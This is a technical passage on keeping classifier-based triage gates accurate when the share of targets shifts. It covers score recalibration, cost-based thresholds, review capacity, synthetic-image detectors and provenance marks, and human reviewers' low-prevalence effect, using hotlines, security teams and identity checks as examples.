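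The prevalence built into a classifier's scores can be far from the real one. EchoNext-Mini uses an electrocardiogram to estimate the probability that a patient has each of eleven heart conditions, and the probability of at least one of them. Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, tested it on 45,878 patients at a hospital that had not supplied its training data. The conditions affected between 0.6% and 22.4% of these patients, but the average scores were all between 0.28 and 0.42. The scores were just as inflated on the model's own test data, so the new hospital was not the cause.

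Otabor and colleagues corrected the scores by adding the log-odds of each condition's prevalence in the training data, which shifts the assumed prevalence from 50% to the training prevalence. On the model's own test data, the average gap between mean score and prevalence fell from 0.251 to 0.014. At the new hospital, where the correction used no local diagnoses, the gap fell from about 0.27 to 0.02. Platt scaling with local diagnoses eliminated it.

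The labels made the most difference for the rarest condition, fluid around the heart. After prior correction, the average score was still about 2.2%, although only 0.6% of patients had the condition. Giving every patient a score of 0.6% would have been more accurate. The correction had used the prevalence in the training data, and using the local prevalence instead would probably have closed much of the gap.

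If the prevalence reflected in a classifier's scores is unknown, the average score on the training data is a better estimate of it than the share of targets in that data. Sipka and colleagues compared the two on a set of small photographs with 100 unevenly represented classes. After calibration and prior correction, accuracy was 34.5% using average scores and 30.4% using label counts. Without any correction it was 31.7%, so correcting with the wrong old prevalence was worse than leaving the scores alone.

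### Setting the threshold from the costs of errors

With calibrated scores, the threshold follows from how bad the operator considers each kind of error. If the gate doesn't flag an item, the expected cost is the probability of a target times the cost of a miss. If it does flag the item, the expected cost is the probability of a non-target times the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is better when the first is larger:

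> score × cost of a miss > (1 − score) × cost of a false alarm

The two sides are equal at

> threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/20, or 0.05. That threshold stays the same when prevalence changes, as long as the operator keeps correcting the scores. If the software can't correct scores, the operator can move the threshold instead. A corrected score of 0.05 means odds of 1 to 19. Dividing those odds by the correction factor of 0.198 gives original odds of about 0.27, so the equivalent threshold on uncorrected scores is 0.21. The operator should use only one of these methods, because applying a threshold of 0.21 to corrected scores would treat a miss as only about four times as bad as a false alarm.

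In version A, the uncorrected threshold of 0.05 would catch about 8,800 targets a month and raise 76,300 false alarms. A threshold of 0.21 would catch about 7,540 and raise 20,200. If each miss counts as much as 19 false alarms, the higher threshold reduces the weighted total of errors by about a third. The gate would also miss about 1,250 more targets a month, which is the right outcome only if a miss really is 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

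Any threshold implies a ratio of how bad a miss is to how bad a false alarm is, even if the operator never chose one. The hypothetical classifier's original threshold corresponds to a calibrated score of about 0.035 before the flood, which makes sense if a miss is 27 times as bad as a false alarm. In version A, the same threshold makes sense only if a miss is 138 times as bad. Keeping the threshold therefore changes the policy, although the change may be defensible at a hotline.

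An operator setting a threshold should account for how errors affect other people. Amazon chose an over-inclusive threshold for its scans of training data, but NCMEC received the false alarms. Missing a child in immediate danger is also worse than missing another copy of a known image, so an operator who can tell such cases apart can give them separate thresholds.

Thresholds tuned for the best F1 don't transfer in the same way. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a hospital alert system whose fixed threshold of 0.72 produced an F1 of only 0.078 on a new group of patients. The scores were still calibrated and ranked patients well, but almost none reached 0.72.

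Godau and colleagues tested the same problem on a broader set of 30 medical image classification tasks. They trained a neural network for each task, then made some classes up to ten times as common as others in the test data. Calibration error generally grew with the size of the shift. Temperature scaling did not prevent this, but their weighted method kept the error close to zero, even when they used slightly wrong prevalences. On the 24 two-class tasks, using recalibrated scores instead of the original ones lowered the expected cost of decisions by 25% on average. Thresholds tuned on the development data were no longer suitable for the shifted test data.

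These experiments support the theory under favourable conditions. Godau and colleagues changed the prevalence by removing images at random, so label shift held by design. The rarer class never fell below about 9% of the images, and misses and false alarms were weighted equally. A fall to 0.2% is much larger and makes small calibration errors at low scores matter more. Recalibration is a basic precaution, yet only one of 53 publications that had used the same image collections explicitly mentioned it.

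A follow-up paper, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), reports that operators could estimate the new prevalences reliably from data for the same 30 tasks. That result doesn't extend to queues where prevalence is well below the false positive rate and unlabelled scores provide little information about prevalence.

Thresholds may need adjusting soon after launch even if nothing is wrong with the classifier. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial installation at two British screening services. The AI initially recommended calling back 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers called back 3.8% and 5.3%. The team raised the thresholds after about two weeks, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The AI's AUC was 0.98 both in earlier tests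 and in the trial.

### When there are more alerts than reviewers can check

The cost formula assumes that someone checks every flagged item. Suppose the operator can pay for 30,000 reviews a month. Before the flood, that was enough to find all 9,000 flagged targets. The table compares ways to handle version A's 108,800 alerts.

| Method | Reviews a month | Targets found |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 30,000 | 2,480 |
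| Highest scores first | 30,000 | 7,650 |
| Quotas in proportion to volume (6,000 for the old intake, 24,000 for the new channel) | 30,000 | 5,400 |
| Quotas based on audit results (28,800 and 1,200) | 30,000 | 9,000 |
| Second-stage classifier | 28,500 | 8,550 |
| Enough reviewers for every alert | 108,800 | 9,000 |

Ranking is the obvious first step because it is free and can triple the number of targets found, though the gain depends on how rare targets are. In the electrocardiogram study, almost half of the patients had some form of heart disease. If a hospital could scan only 10% of them, choosing those with the highest scores would find 19.1% of the cases, compared with 10% for random selection and about 21% for a perfect ranking.

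Ranking items in a single queue doesn't require calibrated scores. Calibration becomes necessary when the operator merges queues from different sources or classifiers, because a score of 0.3 may correspond to a different probability in each.

Quotas reserve some reviews for each source. The figures in the table assume that all the synthetic items arrive through one new channel. If the operator divides reviews by volume, reviewers spend 80% of their time on a channel that contains no targets, and they find fewer targets than if they ranked all alerts together. If an audit has shown where the targets are, the operator can reserve enough reviews to cover every alert from the old intake and use the other 1,200 to sample the new channel. If that sample contains no targets, the channel's 80,000 alerts probably contain no more than about 200. The operator needs to repeat this check every month,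 because senders can move to the channel that gets less attention.

A second classifier can screen the first one's alerts. The example in the table passes 95% of true alerts and 20% of false ones, so reviewers receive about 28,500 alerts, of which 30% are true. The second classifier can be slower and more expensive than the first because it scores 108,800 items instead of five million. But the operator has to measure its error rates on alerts from the first classifier. The false alerts in that group resemble targets, so a second classifier that passes 5% of ordinary non-targets might pass 20% of them. If both classifiers rely on the same features, the second may hardly help.

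Hiring more reviewers is the only option in the table that doesn't require a good ranking, knowledge of where targets arrive, or another classifier. It finds 1,350 more targets a month than ranking does, but takes 78,800 more reviews, or around 2,600 hours at two minutes each. Ranking can start the same day, so the operator can use it while deciding whether the remaining targets justify the extra staff.

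### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction gives each item a set of possible labels that contains the true label with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%, whatever the shape of the score distribution. The method first measures how poorly the true label of each labelled item fits the classifier's scores, then sets a cutoff that about 90% of those measurements don't exceed. For a new item, it includes every label whose measurement is within the cutoff. The guarantee requires new items to come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

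*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) shows in simulations that standard prediction sets contain the true label less often than guaranteed when class shares change. Weighting each labelled item by its class's new share divided by its old share restores the guarantee. Godau and colleagues use the same weights, which are 0.2 and 1.01 in version A.

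The guarantee holds exactly if the operator knows the weights. If the operator estimates them, the guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples and under some technical conditions. Estimated weights did slightly worse than the true ones on a set of wine-quality ratings. *Conformal Bayes under Label Shift* (2026), which develops a related method, also assumes that the weights are known and that each class looks the same as before. Neither method protects the operator of version B.

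A more basic problem for triage is that the guarantee covers all items together. In version A, a gate that labelled every item "non-target" would easily meet a 90% guarantee while missing every target.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also discuss a version with a separate guarantee for each class, which suits a gate better. With 100 labelled targets, the operator could set the threshold at the tenth-lowest of their scores. Averaged over possible samples of 100, at least 90% of new targets would then score at or above the threshold, but the true positive rate at one particular gate could easily be three percentage points lower. This version needs no weights or estimate of prevalence, because label shift doesn't change how targets score. However, it doesn't limit the number of false alarms, and its guarantee fails if targets begin to look different.

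With only two classes, a prediction set can contain both labels, which gives a reviewer little information. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest that calibrated probabilities may be more useful in that case.

### Choosing between correction, recalibration and retraining

The audit determines which repair is appropriate.

| What the audit shows | Repair | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence has changed, but each class scores as before | Correct the prior | A good estimate of the new prevalence |
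| Error rates differ between sources, but scores still rank items well within each one | Recalibrate each source | Labelled items from every source, including targets where there are any |
| Scores no longer rank items well within a source | Retrain | Many labelled examples of the new items, including missed targets |

For pure label shift, retraining is usually not worth the effort. Sipka and colleagues compared prior correction with training a new classifier on examples sampled to match the new class shares. On one large photograph collection, accuracy was 34.3% with no change, 37.3% after correction and 30.0% after retraining. Correction also did better than retraining on the other two collections, although they retrained only once for each comparison. Alexandari and colleagues found that calibrating and then correcting worked better than two methods that retrain on weighted examples.

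In Version B, prior correction isn't enough because the groups within a class score differently. An item with an original score of 0.50 has a corrected score of 0.17, but only about 7% of such items are targets. If the synthetic items all arrive through one new channel, targets still make up 50% of the items with that score in the old intake and none in the new channel. Recalibrating the two sources separately gives the right probability in both. It can also improve the overall ranking, which a single correction can't do, because it moves items from one source ahead of items from the other.

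Khan and Misri found that combining groups can hide calibration errors. Their classifier was overconfident by 22 percentage points on questions with 12 possible answers and underconfident by 5 points on those with three to five. The calibration error was 0.073 for all questions together, but the average over the groups was 0.143. Using a single temperature for all questions raised the overall error to 0.173, while using a separate temperature for each group lowered the group average to 0.073.

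They then set a threshold for answering automatically with at most about 10% errors. With a single threshold, the system could answer 6.9% of questions using the original scores and 46.3% using the recalibrated ones. With the original scores and a separate threshold for each group, it could answer 45.4%. Most of the benefit therefore came from treating the groups separately, so an operator with little time could just set a threshold for each source.

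Recalibration works less well on a source that wasn't in the calibration data. Khan and Misri repeated the procedure on 33 versions of the classifier. It helped 31 of them when the test questions came from the same sets as the calibration questions, but only 21 when the test questions came from a set left out of calibration. A new image generator is likely to cause the same problem.

Operators with many sources can use software to find the groups whose scores need correcting. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Meta uses on hundreds of models. The operator lists features such as country or channel, and a set of decision trees learns where the current scores are too high or too low. The software adjusts the scores and repeats the process until the error on separate validation data stops falling. In live comparisons, the method beat Platt scaling on 24 of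 27 models. Across more than 120 models, it improved calibration for 86% and the area under the precision-recall curve for 77%. These results come from Meta's tests of its own method. Many of Meta's models also have far more labels than a hotline could collect, so a small gate would do better with a few sources chosen by hand.

Recalibration cannot restore a classifier's lost ability to separate targets from other inputs. Suppose that new targets reduce the hypothetical classifier's d′ from 3.3 to 2.3 while prevalence stays at 1%. At the old false positive rate, it catches 61% of targets instead of 90%. Lowering the threshold brings the share caught back to 90% but raises false alarms from 19,800 to about 145,000 a month.

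*A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading* separates the loss due to misplaced thresholds from the loss due to poorer ranking in a classifier for diabetic eye disease. The classifier put 86.4% of images from a new source in the healthiest grade, and its agreement with doctors fell from 0.873 to 0.455, on a scale where 1 is perfect. New thresholds chosen with labels from that source raised agreement to 0.583, recovering about a third of the loss. The rest of the loss came from poorer ranking. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification*, a study of heart-sound classifiers, new thresholds changed very little on a varied set of recordings that the classifiers already ranked poorly.

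Before retraining, the operator should check AUC within each source as well as overall. A new source of high-scoring non-targets can lower the overall AUC even if the classifier still ranks items well within every source. In that case, recalibration would be enough. If AUC has fallen within a source, the operator needs to collect new training examples from random audits as well as from alerts. Retraining changes the classifier's scores and error rates, so the operator also has to set aside enough labelled items to recalibrate it and reset its threshold.

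## Deciding whether to separate real from synthetic items first

Recalibrating each source separately helps most when the synthetic items arrive through a channel of their own. If they come from the same accounts as everything else, the operator may want a synthetic-media detector, a classifier that estimates whether AI made an item. The operator then has four options:

- Use the detector as a filter, so that items it judges synthetic never reach a reviewer.
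- Send items judged real and synthetic to separate queues, each with its own reviewers or deadlines.
- Feed the detector's score into the triage score as one more input.
- Don't separate the items at all.

The filter saves the most work, but it is also the only option under which nobody looks at the diverted items.

### What a filter does to version B

Suppose a detector catches 90% of synthetic items, wrongly diverts 5% of real ones, and makes its errors independently of the triage classifier. If all the targets are real, the detector splits version B's alerts as follows.

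| Alerts | Before the filter | Kept | Diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 9,000 | 8,550 | 450 |
| Real non-targets | 19,800 | 18,810 | 990 |
| Synthetic non-targets | 200,000 | 20,000 | 180,000 |
| All | 228,800 | 47,360 | 181,440 |

Precision rises from 3.9% to about 18%, and reviewers have about a fifth as many alerts to check. But the gate loses 450 targets that the triage classifier had correctly flagged.

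The trade-off is much worse if some of the targets are synthetic. Suppose 40% are, and the classifier flags them as often as real ones. The filter then diverts 3,240 of the 3,600 flagged synthetic targets and 270 of the 5,400 flagged real ones, or 3,510 of 9,000 in total. The whole gate's true positive rate falls from 0.90 to 0.55. Precision among the remaining alerts is still 12%, three times what it was without the filter, so the reviewers would probably think the filter was working well.

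The assumption of independent errors is also optimistic, because the synthetic items that look most like targets may be the most realistic ones, which the detector is most likely to miss. If the detector caught only 70% of the synthetic items among the alerts, 60,000 of them would remain and precision would be about 10%, even if all the targets were real.

### Letting a high triage score outweigh the detector

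Like the AI style of curl's reports, a "synthetic" result is evidence against an alert only if it is rarer among targets than among non-targets. It divides the odds that an alert is true by about 16 when all of version B's targets are real, but by only about 2 when 40% of them are synthetic.

A combined score can weight the detector's result according to how reliable it is, while a filter always treats that result as decisive. The table compares three methods that use the same number of reviews. It assumes that triage scores are normal with equal variance, that synthetic targets score like real ones, and that the detector gives only a yes-or-no result.

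| Method | Targets found if all are real (47,360 reviews) | Targets found if 40% are synthetic (44,300 reviews) |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | 8,550 | 5,490 |
| Highest triage scores, no detector | 7,170 | 7,070 |
| Triage score combined with the detector's result | 8,690 | 7,580 |

The filter does better than simple ranking when all targets are real, but worse once more than about 18% of them are synthetic. The combined score does best in both cases, but the operator needs labelled examples to set its weights, including synthetic targets if there are any. If the operator had set the weights when all targets were real and 40% were later synthetic, the combined score would find about 7,000 targets in 45,800 reviews. That is slightly worse than ranking without a detector but far better than the filter, because an item with a very high triage score still gets a review.

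Separate queues let the operator postpone the decision. In version B, about 0.25% of the diverted alerts are true if all targets are real, and 1.9% if 40% are synthetic. A random sample of 1,000 diverted alerts would contain two or three targets in the first case and about 19 in the second. Reviewing the sample takes about 33 hours at two minutes per alert. An operator should run this check before allowing a filter to discard anything, and repeat it regularly because the synthetic share of targets can grow.

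### How detectors perform outside their benchmarks

The detector in these calculations would have an AUC of about 0.98 if its scores for real and synthetic items were normally distributed with equal variance. Tests give conflicting results on whether operators can buy a detector that good.

*REALIS*, published in September 2026, is among the most demanding tests. It contains 1.43 million images, including synthetic ones from 42 generators. A language model wrote the prompt for each synthetic image from a description of a real one, so that a detector couldn't succeed just by recognising different subject matter. The researchers also built an "Expert" set from recent generators' realistic images, choosing ones that closely matched real photographs in content and quality.

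They retrained a group of detectors on part of the collection and ran them at the default threshold of 0.5. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 16% of real images, but individual rates ranged from under 1% to 59%. The detectors caught an average of 72% of synthetic images on the validation set and 45% on the Expert set.

No single product has these average error rates, but they show how sensitive the filter calculation is to detector errors. In version B, a detector that caught 45% of synthetic items and diverted 16% of real ones would raise precision from 3.9% to only 5.6% and divert 1,440 flagged targets.

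Ordinary handling makes detection even harder. When the researchers compressed, blurred, resized or otherwise altered the Expert images, the average AUC of a selected group of stronger detectors fell from 0.79 to 0.60. The average for detectors used without retraining fell to 0.54, barely better than guessing. The processing was fairly harsh, since about half of the steps used one of the two strongest of five levels, so detection should be easier in a queue of lightly compressed uploads. But copies of old abuse images have often been compressed many times, and a detector could well do worse on them than on the photographs in its test set.

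Results from a dataset of social media images are more hopeful. *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Konstantinidou, Papadopoulou et al., 2025) introduced ITW-SM, a set of 10,000 images from Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X. Half are real images from verified accounts, and half come from accounts and pages that openly share AI-made images. Detectors that had done well on academic benchmarks did much worse on this set. The researchers then retrained four of the detectors, first on laboratory images alone and then with 1.2 million web images added, half of them AI-made.

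| Detector | AUC on ITW-SM, laboratory training images only | AUC with web images added |
|---|---|---|
| NPR | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| DMID | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| SPAI | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| RINE | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The two best results match the detector in the filter calculation, but they may be too optimistic for a triage queue. The AI-made training images came from Twitter (now X), one of the four platforms in the test. Verified accounts and AI artists also post different kinds of pictures, so a detector could classify some images correctly from their subject alone. On the Expert images in *REALIS*, where subjects match more closely, another version of RINE had an AUC of 0.85 after retraining, and 0.63 once the images had been processed.

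Benchmarks can also contain clues that are absent from real queues. In *Déjà VAE*, Pandey (2026) examined Chameleon, a widely used collection of web images, and found that all 14,863 real images were exactly 500 pixels wide, while only one of the 11,170 AI-made images was. A rule based only on width would therefore catch 99.99% of the synthetic images with no false alarms. The earlier comparison of a single detector with an ensemble had the same kind of flaw, because compression settings separated the real faces from the synthetic ones.

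Pandey measured how much the shortcut had helped detectors. One version of the benchmark gave the AI-made images the same sizes as real ones, and another only resized and re-saved them. With false alarms set at 5%, the best detector's catch rate fell from 84% on the original benchmark to 76% on the size-matched version, mostly because of the resizing and compression. Across the detectors tested, this processing lowered catch rates by 5 to 11 percentage points. Removing the shortcut reduced them by at most 4 points, because these detectors resize or crop every image before analyzing it. The published scores were therefore less inflated than the flaw suggests, but a detector that uses image dimensions could get a perfect score and be useless in practice.

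A small change to a generator can defeat some detectors too. One method works because an AI-made image changes very little when it passes again through the decoder, the component that turned the generator's internal representation into pixels. Using the exact decoders of four Stable Diffusion models, Pandey caught 94–100% of their images at a 5% false alarm rate. With nearly identical versions of those decoders, the method caught only 7–42%. An operator who relied on it would have to know which version an offender or fraudster had used.

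These results are for still images, and an operator should test any detector on its own intake before using it, including real items in the condition in which they arrive. When Pandey set thresholds on unprocessed photographs and then re-saved photographs with stronger compression, the false alarm rate of the decoder-based detectors rose from 5% to between 15% and 19%, while a different detector stayed near 5%. Setting the threshold on suitably compressed photographs would have avoided the extra false alarms.

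### What provenance records and watermarks add

Detectors infer an item's origin from its appearance, but a provenance record can provide it directly. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. *C2PA content credentials* (2026), from the news industry standards body IPTC, describes a cryptographically signed record inside the file that lists an image's creator, the edits made and the tools used. If someone changes the image after signing, the record no longer matches it. A watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a faint signal in the content itself. It can survive when a website strips out the record, but attackers have ways to remove watermarks too.

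A valid mark from a generator is strong evidence that AI had some part in the item, but AI may not have made all of it, since some tools also mark edited photographs. C2PA's July 2026 guide, announced in *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026), explains how to record the extent of AI's role. A signed record from a camera is evidence that an item is real, but the camera can also sign a photograph of a synthetic image on a screen.

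Missing provenance marks are very common. IPTC checked 6,845 images from websites, many of them news sites, and found C2PA records in only 15 (0.22%), four of which were on IPTC's own site. One of the 15 records no longer matched its image, which typically happens when a delivery network recompresses the file, and another had an expired certificate.

Even when a generator adds a mark, the system that receives the item may fail to read it. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a March 2026 audit in which a reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, each labelling 67% of them. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) attributes many of the gaps to incompatible formats. Instagram appeared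 to check an older metadata field but not C2PA, LinkedIn did the opposite, and Pinterest could read OpenAI's C2PA records but not Google's.

A missing mark is weak evidence that an item is real. Version B contains four synthetic items for every real one. By Bayes' rule, if an operator could find marks on 67% of the synthetic items and none of the real ones, an unmarked item would still be slightly more likely to be synthetic than real. If marks turned up on 14% of synthetic items, Instagram's rate, an unmarked item would have a 77% chance of being synthetic. A missing mark is even weaker evidence for a hotline. According to IWF, offenders prefer open models that run on their own computers, some of their forums ban cloud services, and they can strip the metadata that their tools leave in a file.

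New laws should make marks more common in ordinary content. Since 2 August 2026, California has required large AI companies to mark their systems' output and offer the public a tool to detect it. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) notes that this first stage covers systems with more than a million monthly users. Duties for large platforms and device makers follow in 2027 and 2028. The EU's rules on marking AI content also took effect on 2 August 2026. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* reports that similar requirements in Washington State begin in February 2027.

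Compliance with the requirement to offer detection tools was poor at first. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* describes a test the publication ran with the human rights group WITNESS. Of the 13 companies tested, seven had no dedicated public detector, according to Compliance Week, and only one company's detector recognised all the images from its own generator. Each tool covers only one company's systems, so an operator might need a dozen of them and still be unable to identify content from open models.

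Camera makers have also been slow to adopt the standard. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) found many of them waiting to see what others would do. *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, written by the standard's promoters at the Content Authenticity Initiative, cites Google's Pixel 10 phone and a professional Sony video camera as signs of progress. Most real photographs will still lack a signed record for years, so an operator can't treat a missing record as a sign of AI.

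### Reaching a child in present danger

The best argument for separation is speed. A new photograph of abuse may show a child whom police can still rescue, while many synthetic images show victims whose abuse ended years ago. At two minutes per alert, version B's 228,800 alerts take about 7,600 hours to review, and the 47,360 left after filtering take about 1,600. If reviewers work through the alerts in order of arrival, they could reach a photograph much sooner if it stays in the main queue. The 5% of real targets that the detector diverts would wait longest, or indefinitely if nobody reviews the diverted items.

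Synthetic images are sometimes as urgent as real ones, contrary to the assumption behind separating them first. IWF describes offenders discussing how to turn ordinary footage of children they know, including hidden-camera footage, into abuse material. The resulting image would be synthetic, yet it could be the only sign that an offender has access to a particular child. On one dark web forum in December 2025, analysts found 202 AI models for making abuse imagery, some of which reproduced the likeness of identified victims. The circulation of new images continues to harm those victims, whether the images are synthetic or real.

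Even experts find it hard to tell real images from synthetic ones. IWF analysts record an image as AI-made only if its source or metadata indicates that, so they treat doubtful images as photographs. This makes their count of synthetic images too low, but treating a synthetic image as real is the safer mistake, because a real image wrongly labelled synthetic could lead investigators to stop looking for the child.

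Synthetic abuse images may also be illegal, depending on the place, which is another reason not to discard them. They are already illegal in the UK, where possessing an AI model that can create them was also due to become an offence on 29 June 2026, according to YJLC's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026). Forty-five US states have laws that explicitly cover AI-made or computer-edited abuse images. IWF notes that a federal district court ruled that the US constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-made material, but not its production. The EU has no uniform ban. In 2025, its police agency, Europol, supported an operation in 19 countries against a group that distributed fully AI-generated abuse material. The operation identified 273 suspects. Europol said the lack of national laws made the investigation exceptionally difficult.

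These differences also give defendants a reason to claim that genuine evidence is synthetic, a tactic known as the "deepfake defence". It is part of what researchers call the "liar's dividend", in which authentic recordings become easier to doubt as people learn how convincing fakes are. The claim helps defendants most where synthetic images are legal or carry a lighter penalty. In the UK the claim wouldn't make the images lawful, but a defendant could still use it to deny that the abuse they show took place. IWF says such arguments have been limited so far in child abuse cases, and YJLC says police are beginning to encounter them.

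A detector's mistakes could strengthen this defence. Suppose a case includes 20 genuine photographs and the detector wrongly flags 5% of real images. If its errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that it calls at least one of the photographs synthetic, and a defence lawyer could cite that result. A hotline that uses a detector should therefore store its output as a provisional score, with the software version and measured error rates, and preserve the original file with any provenance record. Investigators can then explain the score in court, and other evidence, such as the device that held the file, can help settle where the image came from.

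### Choosing for each gate

A hotline that looks for illegal images shouldn't filter out synthetic ones where the law covers them, because it would discard images it is meant to find. It can still tag images by origin for investigators, as Google does. A team looking for children in immediate danger has more reason to use separate queues, but it should rank items by the likely danger to a child and treat origin as one piece of evidence. An apparently synthetic image of a child nobody recognises should stay near the front of the queue. A new version of a known victim's image can usually wait if police have confirmed that the child is safe, though someone still has to work on removing it.

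Security teams gain little from separating AI-written reports from human-written ones, since AI now helps write good reports as well as bad ones. Reviewers' time is better spent checking whether the reported flaw exists.

Identity checks are different because a rule can forbid synthetic photographs even from honest applicants. An operator can then use a detector to enforce the rule, and may reasonably stop every item it flags. But if version B were a queue of applicants, a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of real photographs would stop 49,500 people a month who had followed the rule. The operator would need to offer them another way to prove who they are, such as an in-person appointment.

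## Keeping human reviewers accurate when targets are rare

The estimates so far for the hypothetical queue are based on the assumption that reviewers recognise every target they look at. But people miss targets more often when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. The effect depends on the share of targets among the items a reviewer sees. If reviewers see only alerts, that share is the classifier's precision, which falls from 31% before the flood to 8.3% in version A and 3.9% in version B. A flood of false alarms can therefore make reviewers miss targets that the classifier correctly flagged.

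### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search artificial baggage images for targets. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025). Later experiments found the same problem in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

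Reviewers' accuracy depends on how rare each kind of target is, as well as how rare targets are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to see. Even so, a team that sees plenty of familiar targets could easily miss the first examples of a new kind.

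Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, explain the effect with two thresholds. One is how much evidence a person needs before calling an inspected item a target. The other, the quitting threshold, is how long the person searches before deciding there is no target. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence and give up sooner. Giving up too soon is especially risky with a long video or a folder of images, because the reviewer may never reach the part that matters. With a single selfie, most misses probably come from demanding too much evidence.

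Some misses are slips by people who have got used to pressing "no". *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) explains that letting people correct their last answer removes these errors in simple tasks but doesn't solve the problem in harder ones. An undo button is therefore worth having, but it won't be enough on its own.

### What the 2026 meta-analysis found

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each was between searches in which 1–30% of trials (usually 2–5%) contained a target and searches in which 40–60% did. The table shows the change in criterion and sensitivity (d′) as *g*, a difference in standard deviations.

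| Measure | Average *g* | 95% interval for the average | Range expected in a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | −1.80 | −2.14 to −1.46 | −3.50 to −0.10 |
| Sensitivity | 0.13 | −0.11 to 0.37 | −0.66 to 0.92 |

The negative criterion value means that people became much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change consistently.

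Reviewers can reasonably demand more evidence when targets are rare, since prior correction has the same effect on a classifier's scores. But the operator may have deliberately accepted many false alarms because misses are so harmful. If reviewers then raise their own standard, they change that policy without anyone having decided to.

The shift in criterion was 0.97 standard deviations larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Expertise and time limits made no significant difference, so an operator shouldn't count on experience to protect reviewers from this shift. The shift also grew with the gap in prevalence between the two conditions.

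The result for feedback is less certain than the overall effect. Caruso and colleagues tested 24 possible influences and found two significant results, when chance alone would produce about one. Smaller studies also tended to report larger shifts, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include. The estimated average shift may therefore be too large, but its direction is almost certainly right.

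### When people widen the category instead

People can also make the opposite error. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rarer after the first 200 trials, people began to call some purple dots blue. People also broadened their idea of a threatening face or an unethical research proposal when these became rarer. When blue dots became more common, people's idea of blue narrowed.

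Warning people about the change didn't prevent it, and neither did paying them to stay consistent. If clear cases become rare among a hotline's alerts, analysts might start to judge borderline images illegal. Similarly, a security team might start to accept ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities. If the same people label the audit samples, their wider definition would also hide part of a fall in prevalence. Having reviewers relabel a fixed set of old items, as in the check for a changed definition, would reveal the drift.

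Feedback helps determine which error people make. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, ran the dot task with and without feedback and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10% partway through. After the cut, people called fewer dots blue if they got feedback and more if they didn't. Sensitivity stayed about the same in both conditions.

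Lyu and colleagues suggest that when targets become rare, people try to keep answering as they did before, but the information they have depends on whether they get feedback. Without feedback, they know only their own answers, so they notice that they are saying "no" more often and compensate by saying "yes" to doubtful items. With feedback, they also see their errors, which are now mostly false alarms, and compensate by saying "yes" less often.

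The effect of feedback can continue after the feedback stops. In a second experiment, which used rounded and bumpy shapes instead of dots, people who received feedback first kept their strict standard without it and didn't widen the category.

The widening of the target category seems weaker in search tasks than in simple classification. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025), both experts and novices became stricter about calling blood cells abnormal when they received feedback. Without feedback, their criterion didn't change significantly, so operators can't assume that withholding feedback will make reviewers lenient enough to offset the low-prevalence effect.

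At real checkpoints, reviewers usually hear only about their wrongful rejections. Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020), in *You shall not pass*, point out that identity checkers find out they have rejected a genuine customer when that person produces another document, but may never learn that they have accepted an impostor. Appeals and complaints on online platforms have the same bias, so reviewers there probably learn to flag less.

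Telling reviewers about their misses may counteract this bias. Kunar and colleagues had people search simulated mammograms and told them they had missed more cancers than they really had. The participants became too ready to report cancer. An operator shouldn't deceive its staff, but it can show them the real misses that audits uncover. Each operator would have to test whether accurate reports are enough to correct the bias.

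### Inserting known targets

A probe is a known target that the operator mixes in with ordinary items. After the reviewer answers, the software reveals that the item was a probe and whether the reviewer found it. Airports in many countries use a version called threat image projection, which adds a fictitious gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. They use it mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance.

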